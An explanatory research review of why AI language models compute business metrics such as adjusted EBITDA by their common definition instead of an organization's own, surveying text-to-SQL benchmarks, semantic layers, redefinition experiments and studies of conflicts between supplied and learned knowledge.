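# When AI systems compute a metric by its common definition instead of the organization's own

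## What it means to compute a metric by the wrong definition

A metric is a number that an organization calculates by a fixed rule to track part of its business. Deloitte's *Certain Financial or Operating Metrics*, a guide for companies that report to the US securities regulator, gives same-store sales, subscriber numbers, occupancy rates and monthly active users as examples. The rules behind these names are not uniform. Same-store sales, for instance, usually means sales from shops that were already open a year earlier, but Deloitte notes that the definition frequently varies by company and industry.

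When someone asks an AI language model for a metric, the model has to use some definition of it. The local definition is the one the organization has set for its own use. The common definition is the one that appears most often in textbooks and public text, so it is the one a model is most likely to have learned. Substitution means computing a metric by the common definition when the local one applies. The user then gets a correctly calculated figure for a slightly different quantity, labeled with the name of the metric they asked for.

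### An example: adjusted EBITDA

A hypothetical company has an operating profit of 40 million for the year. Its accountants calculated that figure by deducting, among other costs, 15 million for depreciation and amortization (the year's share of the cost of long-lived assets such as machines and patents), 10 million for stock compensation (pay in shares) and 5 million for restructuring (such as closing a plant).

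EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Adding the 15 back to the 40 gives 55. Strictly, the calculation starts from net income, which is how *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, defines "earnings". Net income can include items that operating profit leaves out, but the invented company has none, so the result is still 55.

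Adjusted EBITDA also adds back other costs that management does not regard as part of the ordinary running of the business. The name does not specify which costs those are. Companies commonly add back both the stock compensation and the restructuring cost, which gives 70. This company's written policy treats stock compensation like any other pay and forbids adding it back, so its adjusted EBITDA is 60.

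| | EBITDA | Adjusted EBITDA, common definition | Adjusted EBITDA, local definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Depreciation and amortization | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| Stock compensation | | +10 | |
| Restructuring | | +5 | +5 |
| Result | 55 | 70 | 60 |

There is good evidence that 70 is the common answer. Kokini and Yozzo write in *Markets' Treatment of Stock-Based Compensation Can Distort Valuations* that public companies reporting adjusted EBITDA "almost always" add stock compensation back. They counted 801 such companies among 1,920 US public companies with revenues of at least $100 million in 2023, up from 509 in 2019. The public text used to train a model probably includes many examples of the calculation done this way.

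The common definition varies by industry. *To Exclude or Not to Exclude*, by the consultancy Equity Methods, reviewed the latest earnings releases of 472 S&P 500 companies in early 2026. Only about 25% of them excluded stock compensation from their adjusted figures, but the share was 75% among technology companies and 5% among industrial companies. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Equity Methods counted every company, including those that publish no adjusted figures. Still, a model that has learned adjusted EBITDA largely from technology companies may also exclude stock compensation when it computes the metric for a manufacturer.

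If the model answers 70, a finance manager who reviews the figure will find little to object to, because every input matches the accounts, the addition is right and the label is the one the manager asked for. Adjusted EBITDA is normally well above plain EBITDA anyway. Kokini and Yozzo put the average gap at about five percentage points of revenue across more than 450 companies in 2019–22. Comparing the figure with competitors' will also reassure the manager, since most of them will have added back their stock compensation too. But the error can matter a good deal. If a loan agreement requires adjusted EBITDA of at least 65 under the company's own definition, the company will appear to comply when its correct figure, 60, breaches the agreement.

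Two definitions of a metric can give similar figures under the same name. The chip maker NVIDIA first reported non-GAAP operating income (operating profit with adjustments to the figure under GAAP, the official US accounting rules) of $137,300 million for its fiscal year 2026. From fiscal 2027, it counts stock compensation as a cost in its adjusted figures. NVIDIA's *Non-GAAP Historical Financial Tables including Stock-Based Compensation Expense* restates fiscal 2026 operating income on the new basis as $130,914 million, less than 5% from the original figure, and earnings per share as $4.64 instead of $4.77. A model that applied the old definition to fiscal 2027 would produce a number of about the right size.

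A model can use the wrong formula and still return the right number in some periods. The two versions of adjusted EBITDA in the table differ only by stock compensation, so they are equal in any quarter when the company records none. A reviewer who checks only that quarter won't catch the error.

*Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a database query that agrees with a definition on current data and one that conforms to it. A query agrees if it gives the same number as the definition today, but it conforms only if it does so on every permissible set of data. In the paper's example, one definition of January sales subtracts a refund in the month of the refund, and another subtracts it in the month of the original sale. Both give the same January total when the database contains no refunds, but the totals differ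 as soon as one January sale is refunded in February.

In the researchers' main test, there were 144 pairings in which the query did not conform to the definition, and in 63 of those (44%) the query still gave the right number on the current data. The researchers wrote the definitions and the small sales ledgers themselves, so the 44% figure does not estimate the rate in real company books. They also studied changes from an old company policy to a new one, rather than differences between common and local definitions. The same logic applies to those differences, because only a discriminating case, meaning a test case whose data make the two definitions give different numbers, can expose the error.

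### Where definitions can differ

In the EBITDA example the formula differs, but many other disagreements are about which records go into it. *GROUND* (2026), a paper on approved metric definitions for company data, defines service revenue for vehicle dealers. The formula adds the labor and parts that customers paid for. The definition also counts only repair orders that are closed, retail, posted and active, and assigns revenue to the date the order closed. Someone who knew only the formula would include unfinished orders, and using the opening date would move some revenue to a different month.

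A query can also count the wrong unit. The dealers' data hold one row for each line of a repair order, so counting rows overstates the number of orders. The entry in *GROUND* therefore counts distinct order numbers. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026) defines "Net New Leads" as the number of distinct customer accounts among records with a particular marker. Time windows vary too, so an "active customer" may be one who bought something in the past 30 days or in the past year.

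Ratios also require a choice of denominator, which can change a fraud rate considerably. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, fraud made up 0.033% of European card payments by value in 2024, but 0.015% by number. For credit transfers, it was 0.001% by value and 0.002% by number. The rate by value equals the rate by number times the ratio of the average fraudulent payment to the average payment. A fraudulent card payment averaged €76, against about €36 for all card payments, which roughly doubles the rate. A fraudulent credit transfer averaged €2,155, against €5,370 for all credit transfers, which more than halves it. A bank that measures fraud by number but receives rates by value will therefore see card fraud overstated and transfer fraud understated, and every figure will still look plausible.

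### How a model receives the task

In the simplest case, a user types a request, called the prompt, and pastes in the figures. The user or the company's software may also attach a spreadsheet for the model to write formulas in, or documents such as an accounting manual.

For larger datasets, companies use text-to-SQL, which turns a question in ordinary language into a SQL database query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example "How many orders were placed in 2023?" The system has to translate "how many" into an instruction to count rows and "in 2023" into a condition on the year column. If a company does not count canceled orders, the query also needs a condition to exclude them, but nothing in the question indicates this.

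A model fills gaps in the supplied text with knowledge it learned in training. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights set during training. A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied text disagrees with this learned knowledge. Research on these conflicts began with factual questions. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Longpre and colleagues changed the answers in reading passages and found that models sometimes still gave the answer they had memorized.

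Some companies place a semantic layer between users and the database. This is a maintained store of approved metric definitions, filters and links between tables. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, distinguish two forms. One is a plain-language document that goes into the prompt, which the model can still misapply. The other is software that holds the definitions as code and builds the query itself, so the model only picks the metric. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells the software form. A semantic layer can also record that a definition is missing. In *GROUND*, the entry for customer lifetime value states that no definition exists and adds, "Do not invent a formula."

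### Three routes to the same wrong number

An answer of 70 where the policy gives 60 can come about in three ways, and discussions of the problem often run them together.

The model may never have had the local definition. It may be in a manual that nobody connected to the system, or only the accounting staff may know it. Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested this situation in one half of their experiment, where models answered questions about a retailer's sales using only the layout of the database. For measures such as return rate and inventory turnover, the models wrote plausible approximations of the intended formulas.

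In other cases, the company supplied the definition but the model did not find or read it. Many systems search a manual and put only the passages that look relevant into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes between a search that misses the right source and a final prompt that lacks the passage with the answer. Even when the prompt includes the passage, the model can overlook it in a long text.

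*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,066 business questions, most of which depended on a company's private rules. It measured execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query. The best system reached 15.9% with the full background document and 21.4% with a short extract of the relevant rules. Finding the rule was therefore only a small part of the difficulty. Even with the extract, the system failed on nearly four in five questions, and many of these called for long, complicated queries.

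The remaining possibility is that the model reads the local definition and uses the common one anyway. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, found evidence that a word's common meaning still influences models after the word is redefined. Wang gave small open models definitions such as "doctor" meaning "forest", asked for a word related to "doctor", and measured how strongly each model preferred "forest" to "hospital". In all 11 models, the average preference for the newly defined meaning was weaker than when the definition used a word without strong associations. A weaker preference need not change the answer, and in Wang's worked example the model still favored "forest". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists the complete failure, in which a model ignores the retrieved text and answers from learned knowledge, and notes that this failure is invisible when the learned answer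 happens to be right.

The answer is 70 in all three situations, but the fixes differ. If the definition is missing, someone needs to write it down and supply it. If the definition was supplied but went unread, the fix is better search or shorter documents. Neither fix works when the model reads the definition and overrides it. A record of the final prompt shows whether the definition was included. If it was, one can give the model the definition alone, in a sentence or two, and ask again. A change to 60 suggests that the model had overlooked the rule in the longer text.

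Substitution differs from arithmetic errors and invented data. If the model applied the company's policy but added 40, 15 and 5 to get 65, it would have made an arithmetic error, which redoing the sum would reveal. If it used a restructuring cost of 12 that appears nowhere in the accounts, it would have invented data, which anyone who traced the inputs to their source would notice. The answer 70 passes both checks, and only a comparison of the formula with the company's policy reveals the fault. Published error counts seldom list these errors separately. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, for instance, use "silent hallucination" for any query that runs and returns a wrong result, whether the model chose the wrong column, linked the tables wrongly or used the wrong formula.

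### Four views and three questions

Views on why substitution happens and how to fix it fall into four broad groups. The first is that the model guessed because it wasn't given the organization's definition, and will mostly follow the definition once it has it. The second is that learned meanings persist even when the prompt contains a clear definition, so supplying one is not enough. Proponents of the third view care less about the cause and want software, in the form of a semantic layer, to calculate each metric in the approved way instead of the model. The fourth view, from accounting, is that people who prepare figures also change what a metric includes while keeping its name, so the model would need supervision just as they do.

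These views differ on frequency, detection and control. Frequency means how often a model departs from a definition it has received. One measure is the substitution rate, which counts the test cases where the model used either the common or the local definition and gives the share where it used the common one. If models substitute only because they lack the local definition, this rate should fall close to zero once the definition is in the prompt. Some substitution should remain if learned meanings persist, mainly for the most familiar terms.

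A reviewer who suspects that the model was not given the organization's definition can start by checking the prompt. If they suspect instead that the model keeps using a meaning it learned in training, they need test cases in which the two definitions give different results. An accountant would ask for a reconciliation, which lists each adjustment between the official figure and the adjusted one and would show the forbidden 10 for stock compensation on its own line. People disagree about whether better documents are enough to prevent the error, whether software must set the formula, and whether the policies and reviews that accountants apply to one another also work on a model.

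## The view that the model was never given the definition

Suppose two companies have identical accounts, but one adds stock compensation back when it calculates adjusted EBITDA and the other does not. If each gives the same model its accounts and asks for adjusted EBITDA, the model receives the same text both times. Apart from random variation, it will give both companies the same answer, so one gets a wrong number. A more capable model would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two companies.

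On this view, substitution is a sensible response to missing information, because the common definition is most likely to be right. If 80% of the companies that report a metric calculate it the same way, a model that uses their formula will be right for 80% of companies, while any other formula will be right for 20% at most. A new analyst without a manual would make the same choice. The remedy is to write down the organization's definitions and supply them with the question.

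Many metrics leave more choices open than adjusted EBITDA does. In an account of how its staff query company data, Anthropic (2026) notes that to count active users, a model needs a definition that specifies which actions make a user active and whether fraudulent users count. The right definition can even depend on who is asking. Chen, Bundele and colleagues (2025) report in *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* that "click-through rate" means different things to LinkedIn employees who work on notifications and those who work on search.

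### The paired benchmark of April 2026

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the remedy on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were leading models at the time. They used a public sample database of a fictional retailer, Contoso, with 25 tables and sales from 2007 to 2009. They asked 100 questions at five levels of difficulty, from simple counts to questions that used ambiguous business terms.

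Each model answered every question under two conditions. In one, the prompt contained the question and the layout of all the tables. In the other, it also contained an 8,969-character document that an analyst familiar with the data had written by hand. The models had one attempt at each query and could not run or correct it. The researchers ran the queries, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each result matched the reference query's result. One reference query ran out of memory, which left 99 questions.

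Cube's *semantic-layer-benchmark*, the public repository for the experiment, lists the document's contents, which include formulas, quirks of the data and 13 explicit instructions to the model. Some of its rules, in paraphrase, are these:

| Subject | Rule in the document | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | Units returned divided by units sold, from the online-sales table | A plausible but different formula |
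| "Sales" with no channel named | Online sales only | The wrong sales table |
| Stock on hand | The latest daily count for each product and store | A sum of all the daily counts, about 1,000 times too high |
| Discounts | Promotion number 1 means "no discount" | Totals that include sales without a discount |
| Current date | December 31, 2009, the last day in the data | No results, because the query counts back from today |

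In an example with invented figures, a user asks, "What was our return rate last quarter?" The model has only the table layout, which shows one table for online sales and another for sales through all channels. If it uses the all-channel table, where customers returned 500 of 50,000 units in the last quarter of 2009, it will report 1%. With the document, it uses the online table, where customers returned 200 of 10,000 units, and reports 2%. The 1% doesn't look wrong, whereas a user would notice if the query counted back from today's date, because it would return nothing.

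The document helped all three models. In the table, "newly right" counts the questions a model answered correctly only with the document, and "newly wrong" counts those it answered correctly only without it.

| Model | Table layout only | With the document | Gain in points | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 17.2 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 22.2 | 30 | 8 |
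| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 23.2 | 27 | 4 |

Gains of this size are very unlikely to be chance (p ≤ 0.0015 for each model). The three models were statistically indistinguishable from one another, both with the document and without it, though the researchers acknowledge that a test with 99 questions can easily miss a real difference of five points. Still, Sonnet with the document clearly beat Opus without it, even though Opus is a larger and more expensive model.

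Less substitution can explain only part of the gain. Adding up daily stock counts, for example, misreads the data, and no textbook defines stock that way. The researchers did not separate such errors from wrong metric formulas. The document's author had also seen the data, though not the final questions, and the researchers accept that someone who did not know the benchmark might have covered less of what the models needed.

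Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong when the models had the document. Rumiantsau and Fokeev attribute most of these errors to calculations the document did not cover, such as percentiles and correlations, and to long queries where a small slip changed the output. A few questions were ambiguous. This fits the view that models fail where they lack a definition. But the researchers did not report how often a model broke a rule that the document did contain, which would show whether learned meanings persist even when a model has the definition.

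Cube's repository calls the 68% score a floor, on the grounds that a fuller document would raise it. That may be so, but Anthropic found that after a certain point, three successive rounds of additions to its own documents lowered accuracy.

### Definitions in large companies

The idea that models need business context predates the current models. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurer's claims and policies. It answered 16.7% correctly when given the layout of 13 database tables, and 54.2% when given an ontology, a formal description of the business's concepts and how they relate.

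Missing definitions explain only part of that gap. One sample question asks for the total loss on each policy and says to add loss payments, loss reserves, expense payments and expense reserves. The query needs nine tables, and GPT-4, given only the table layout, answered none of the questions that needed more than four. The ontology supplied meanings and also made the queries easier to write, because software from data.world, the researchers' employer, translated queries about business concepts into queries on the underlying tables. The 16.7% is also out of date. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* reuses 11 of the questions, and *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports the dbt Labs benchmark's score for direct queries on the original tables as 64.5%.

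Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* describes the Contoso document as an afternoon's work for an analyst. LinkedIn has millions of tables, many of them overlapping, so its engineers built a chatbot that collects definitions from material the company already has. It takes descriptions of tables and columns from an internal catalog and uses logs of past queries to identify which tables employees use most and how they usually combine them. It gets explanations of jargon from company wikis, and example queries from both wikis and code repositories. Employees can also add notes in the chat window.

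When someone asks a question, the software first narrows the search to tables that the person or their part of the company uses. By default, it infers the product area from the organization chart, which helps with terms like click-through rate. It then selects about seven tables, along with relevant examples and notes, and a model writes the query.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of each source by removing the sources in turn, a method called ablation. They used 133 questions from ten product areas and counted answers that were correct or nearly correct. The table shows the results from top to bottom as the model received more information.

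| Information supplied | Correct or close |
|---|---|
| Table layouts only | 9% |
| Plus groups of tables used by each team | 11% |
| Plus descriptions of tables and columns | 24% |
| Plus example queries | 49% |
| Plus employees' notes and explanations of jargon | 42% |
| Plus table popularity and common combinations | 48% |

Example queries raised the score most. A past query for click-through rate contains the definition in a form the model can copy, with the columns, filters and dates already chosen. The written notes, which most resemble a manual of definitions, appeared to lower the score. The engineers suspect that irrelevant notes were the cause. However, they ran each configuration only once, and the seven-point drop amounts to about nine questions, so it could be chance. They also used GPT-4o, now an old model, both to write the queries and to grade them.

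Human experts who reviewed the production version rated 53% of its answers correct or close to correct. The most common fault was a wrong filter, in 24% of answers, while only 4% combined tables wrongly. An organization's own definition of a metric often differs from the common one in the filters it applies.

### When the definition is in the prompt

Anthropic's results are mixed on whether supplying the definition is enough. On its internal test questions, Claude got no more than 21% right without written guidance and more than 95% with it. The guidance covered which tables to use and how to carry out an analysis as well as what terms mean, so definitions alone don't explain this gain either.

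Anthropic then gave Claude access to thousands of files of past queries. Accuracy changed by less than one point, although transcripts showed that Claude had read from the files before every answer. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions it got wrong, but a definition in an old query is of little use if the model can't tell that it applies. LinkedIn's examples may have worked better because its engineers had filtered them for quality and added descriptions that made them easier to match to a question.

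A system given selected business documents can still make errors. *UniDataAgent* (2026) describes a test with 22 real company questions that depended on choosing the right metric, population or period. A system that retrieved business documents answered 18 correctly, and one that retrieved structured definitions linked to the data answered 20. The two-question difference is too small to show which system is better, and poor retrieval could have caused the document system's four failures.

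Some failures with full information have nothing to do with definitions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the necessary details missing from 300 database questions, and it still answered 129 incorrectly. They attribute these failures to the difficulty of writing the queries. The low scores that Liao and colleagues found on EntSQL are hard to interpret for the same reason.

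### Unwritten, contradictory and outdated definitions

An organization can't give a model a definition that nobody has written down. Peng and Zhao (2026) observe in *Self-service data analytics in Slack* that data teams' conventions usually "live in someone's head". Anthropic tried having a model generate definitions from tables and query logs, but this failed. The definitions looked plausible but preserved the ambiguities they were supposed to remove, and they gave worse results than a smaller set that people had curated.

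*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that searches the company's Slack messages and shared documents for the agreed definitions of key metrics. It can also save a user's correction for later questions. Searching helps when the knowledge exists but is scattered, but not when the company has never decided on a definition.

Supplying more text can make matters worse if two teams define a term differently. A model that receives both definitions has to choose between them, and the one closer to common usage may seem safer. Anthropic's answer is to keep one approved dataset for a concept such as revenue, with a clear owner, and to retire the near-duplicates. That requires a decision by the organization, and even Cube concedes that no model upgrade will produce correct answers for a team that hasn't agreed on what revenue means.

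Definitions also go out of date. Anthropic saw accuracy on its test questions fall from about 95% to about 65% in a month as its data changed and nobody updated the guidance. Its engineers now keep the guidance in the same repository as the code that builds the tables, and an automatic check flags changes to reporting tables that don't also change the guidance.

Following an outdated document can produce the same number as substituting the common definition. For fiscal 2027, a model that followed NVIDIA's old policy on stock compensation would get the same result as one that ignored the new policy and used the definition common among technology companies. Deleting the old policy would not fully solve the problem because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a user may legitimately ask for a historical figure on its original basis. The prompt therefore has to specify which version applies to which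 request.

### Whether the model should ask

A human analyst who lacked a definition could ask for it. *ConDABench* (2025) gives the example of a user who requests an "efficiency ratio". A model may assume this means output divided by input when the user had another formula in mind, and it would do better to ask.

Models have rarely asked for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones reasonably well, often 60–80% of the time. When simply given the question, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Adding relevant passages to the prompt lowered the rate further. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

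When models can ask for clarification, newer ones do so more often, and asking can help a great deal. After discarding the 129 questions that Claude Opus 4.8 could not solve with full information, Li and colleagues tested it on the remaining 171. It answered 22.8% correctly when it had to write a query at once, and 74.3% when it could explore the database and ask a simulated user questions. Some of that gain may come from the exploration. The model also tended to stop asking too soon, raising on average 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in a question. In 40% of all cases, it guessed correctly, reaching the right answer with at least one ambiguity unresolved.

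Telling the model to ask ten questions raised accuracy to 88.9%, but about half of its questions were unimportant or unanswerable. The researchers also tried having separate software keep a list of the model's planned questions and block the final query until the model had asked or deliberately dropped each one. With this method, accuracy reached 81.3% with about four questions per task.

In another variant, the model received all the database information at the start. It asked fewer questions, and accuracy fell to 69.6%. Together with Su and Cardie's finding about passages in the prompt, this suggests that supplying an incomplete manual is risky, since the model may treat it as complete and stop asking about missing terms.

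A model also has to notice that something is missing before it can ask about it. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward without naming a year, and the gap is visible because the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. But nothing in a set of accounts shows that the company has its own definition of adjusted EBITDA, and the manager who requested the figure may not know the policy on stock compensation either.

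Xu and colleagues explain that if a user does not answer the system's question, OpenAI's system proceeds with "sensible defaults", such as the past seven or 30 days for a question about growth. When the organization's definition of a metric is missing, the sensible default is the common definition, so the system can still substitute it if the user doesn't reply. The system lists its assumptions beside each answer, so a user who knows the organization's definition has a chance to catch the error.

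## The view that learned meanings override supplied ones

Suppose the finance manager pastes the company's policy into the prompt, so the model has both the accounts and the rule against adding back stock compensation. If missing information were the whole problem, the model should now answer 60, but on the second view it could still answer 70. In training, the model saw "adjusted EBITDA" many times, usually beside a calculation that added stock compensation back, and it sees the company's version only once, in the prompt. It predicts each word of its answer from what it has learned as well as from the prompt, so the usual calculation may override the policy.

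If learned meanings override supplied ones, a made-up term should cause less trouble than a familiar one, because the model has no learned meaning for it. Wang found this difference in the experiment that redefined "doctor" as "forest", even though the example prompt told the model to use only the supplied glossary.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found a related pattern when models had no definition. They created vocabularies for an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group and tested models with multiple-choice questions about the terms. GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, got 36.5% of the questions wrong when the term was a familiar word with a new meaning, but only 12.7% when it was an invented word. A familiar term can therefore cause more errors than an unfamiliar one, so a company might get better results if it called its metric "policy 12 earnings" than if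 it kept the name "adjusted EBITDA".

### Redefining familiar words

The best-known test of this view is Redefine, one of 11 winning entries in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entries. Redefine has 1,244 questions that give a common symbol or word a new meaning and then ask something simple about it. The standard example is "Redefine π as 462", followed by a request for the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the usual one.

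In every family of models tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. All the smallest models beat the 50% expected from guessing, while more than half of the largest scored 50% or less. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the usual meanings more firmly and so relied less on the prompt. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same trend when models were given new values for physical constants and units of measure. Larger models were also more confident in their wrong answers.

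These results no longer hold, at least for the strongest models. Developers had trained most of the models in the contest only to predict text, not to follow instructions. When Wu and Xiao ran the 1,244 Redefine questions on models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the new meaning in 95.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 99.8%, with only two or three failures. Both models gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time when the researchers removed the redefinition, so they had followed the new meaning despite having learned the usual meaning of symbols such as π. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model from the same autumn, followed the new meaning in only 63.0% of cases, so the problem remains in at least one recent model.

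*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* covers a wider range of models. The researchers gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns new English meanings, for example telling the model that the word for "programmer" means "apple", and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them. The models used the new meaning in 75% of translations and the familiar one in 19%, averages that include prompts telling the model to ignore the new meaning. When the prompt gave the new meaning as a plain dictionary entry, the models used it 82% of the time.

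As predicted, models used the supplied meaning less often for familiar words, but the difference was modest: 71% for the most common words and 79% for the rarest. The larger model in each family used the supplied meaning more often, the reverse of the result in Redefine. Rates ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B, an old and small model, to 98% for Gemma-3-27B.

Letting a model reason before it answers can almost eliminate the problem. In the translation test, Qwen3-8B used the new meaning 57% of the time when it answered immediately and 99% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.5 used the new meaning close to 100% of the time even without reasoning, unless the prompt told it to ignore the definition.

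The wording and placement of a definition affect whether a model uses it. When the researchers changed "means" to "may mean", the share of translations with the new meaning fell from 75% to 57%. Accounting manuals contain many similar hedges, such as "adjusted EBITDA generally excludes", which could lead a model to use the common definition instead. Stating the rule five times in a row did not help, but stating it once before the task and once after the sentence to translate raised the rate to 87%.

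In the same experiment, seven of the nine models also made the opposite error, using the new meaning more than half the time even when the prompt told them to ignore it. GPT-5.5 followed that instruction reliably when it could reason, but reasoning made both Qwen models even more likely to use the new meaning. If a company leaves a superseded policy in the prompt with a note not to use it, some models may apply it anyway. Removing the old policy is safer, unless someone needs a figure calculated under it.

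### When later text uses the term loosely

A prompt that contains a policy usually contains other text too, which may include emails and reports by people who use the policy's term in its everyday sense. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, studied a small version of this situation. They made 870 ordered pairs from 30 common words and told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, to interpret one word in each pair as the other. They then gave it an unfinished sentence and measured the probability of each word as the next one.

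In the paper's running example, the prompt redefines "letter" as "mouse" and the unfinished sentence is "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all the pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the instructed word (here, "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. So the model did apply the instruction. These figures are average probabilities, not the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

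The researchers then inserted another sentence between the instruction and the test, without saying it was related to the definition. The effect depended on how that sentence used the two words. The table shows the four cases adapted to the same example, with simplified sentences.

| Sentence after "letter" is redefined as "mouse" | What it suggests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | "Letter" means mouse, as instructed | Almost none |
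| "The letter came by post" | "Letter" keeps its ordinary meaning | Weaker preference for "letter", but no reversal |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse" is still the word for a mouse | The model prefers "mouse" again |
| "The mouse came by post" | "Mouse" means letter, the opposite of the instruction | The model prefers "mouse" again |

One ordinary English sentence, "The mouse eats crumbs", was enough to reverse the instruction. Such sentences had little effect when the prompt contained no redefinition, so the model was not just copying whatever came last.

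The results do not show that one careless email could cancel a company's policy. Suppose the policy defines an active customer as someone who has paid for an order in the past 90 days, and an email calls everyone on the mailing list an active customer. The email uses the redefined term in its loose sense, as "The letter came by post" does, and such sentences only weakened the instruction. Sentences like "The mouse eats crumbs" changed which word the model chose, but the business equivalent would be an email about "people who paid for an order in the past 90 days", which does not contradict the policy. This kind of reversal might not affect a metric, because the model has to choose records and produce a number, not choose between words.

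The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one model, which answered without reasoning, and from 30 words that recur across the pairs. Many of the pairs would seem odd to a person too, because they mix nouns with verbs or adjectives. The pattern held across four other wordings of the instruction, but the researchers tried these on only 56 pairs. The study is a reason to test a company's model with realistic emails in the prompt, but it does not predict how often a larger model would make errors.

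If an email openly contradicts the policy, which one a model follows can depend on where each appears. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of conflicting instructions. The models followed the first instruction 72–95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23–63% of the time when they were in separate messages. A model may therefore follow a policy at the top of a message despite a contrary line further down, but abandon it if the user sends the contrary line in a later message. The user would seldom find out, because at most 2.9% of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

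### Documents that contradict known facts

Most research on this view concerns facts rather than definitions. Researchers ask a model a question, show it a document with a different answer, and record which answer it then gives. The results have varied widely. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models kept to their learned answers about 47% of the time in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, but followed the document about 96% of the time in a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues.

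Jeripity Venkata argues that such studies put models in different situations but compare the results as if the situations were the same. In the simplest situation, the model sees one document and answers. In another, it has already given its own answer when the document arrives. In a third, the task states which source to trust. To compare these situations, Jeripity Venkata's study made 9,970 calls to five models, most of them about 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. The contrary document was a single sentence that named someone else. The study used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each fact was.

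| Model | Followed a lone contrary sentence | Followed it after giving its own answer | Same, obscure facts | Same, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

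Four of the five models almost always accepted the lone sentence. Once they had stated their own answer, all but Gemini became much more resistant, especially about well-known facts. DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect hedging, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

Managers often ask for adjusted EBITDA, get 70, notice that something is off and only then paste in the policy. The model's own 70 is already in the conversation by then, so it would be safer to start a new one with the policy at the top. When a single message told GPT-5.5 what it had supposedly said earlier, it still followed the contrary sentence 98.2% of the time. The earlier answer had to be in the conversation as the model's own words to have an effect. The comparison is imperfect because the longer conversation also introduced the contrary sentence with "New source disagrees", which might have made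 the models less likely to follow it.

The study also separates how often a fact appears in a model's training data from how consistently sources report it. The distinction matters for metrics because adjusted EBITDA is very common in public text but has no single formula. Popularity predicted resistance. Consistency, measured by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, did not. If metrics work the same way, a model could resist a company's definition of adjusted EBITDA even though public definitions differ. But the edit count covers the whole entry, not just the fact in question, so it may have been too crude to detect an effect.

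Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to the quality of the documents. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage. A passage about *The Dark Knight* altered in this way might name a new director but still contain details that fit only Christopher Nolan. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer throughout. Incoherence probably explains part of the gap, but the May 2026 study did not test it directly. Its documents were sentences with no supporting detail, and three models still followed them at least 97.6% of the time. The two earlier studies were three years apart, so improvements in the models may also explain some of the gap.

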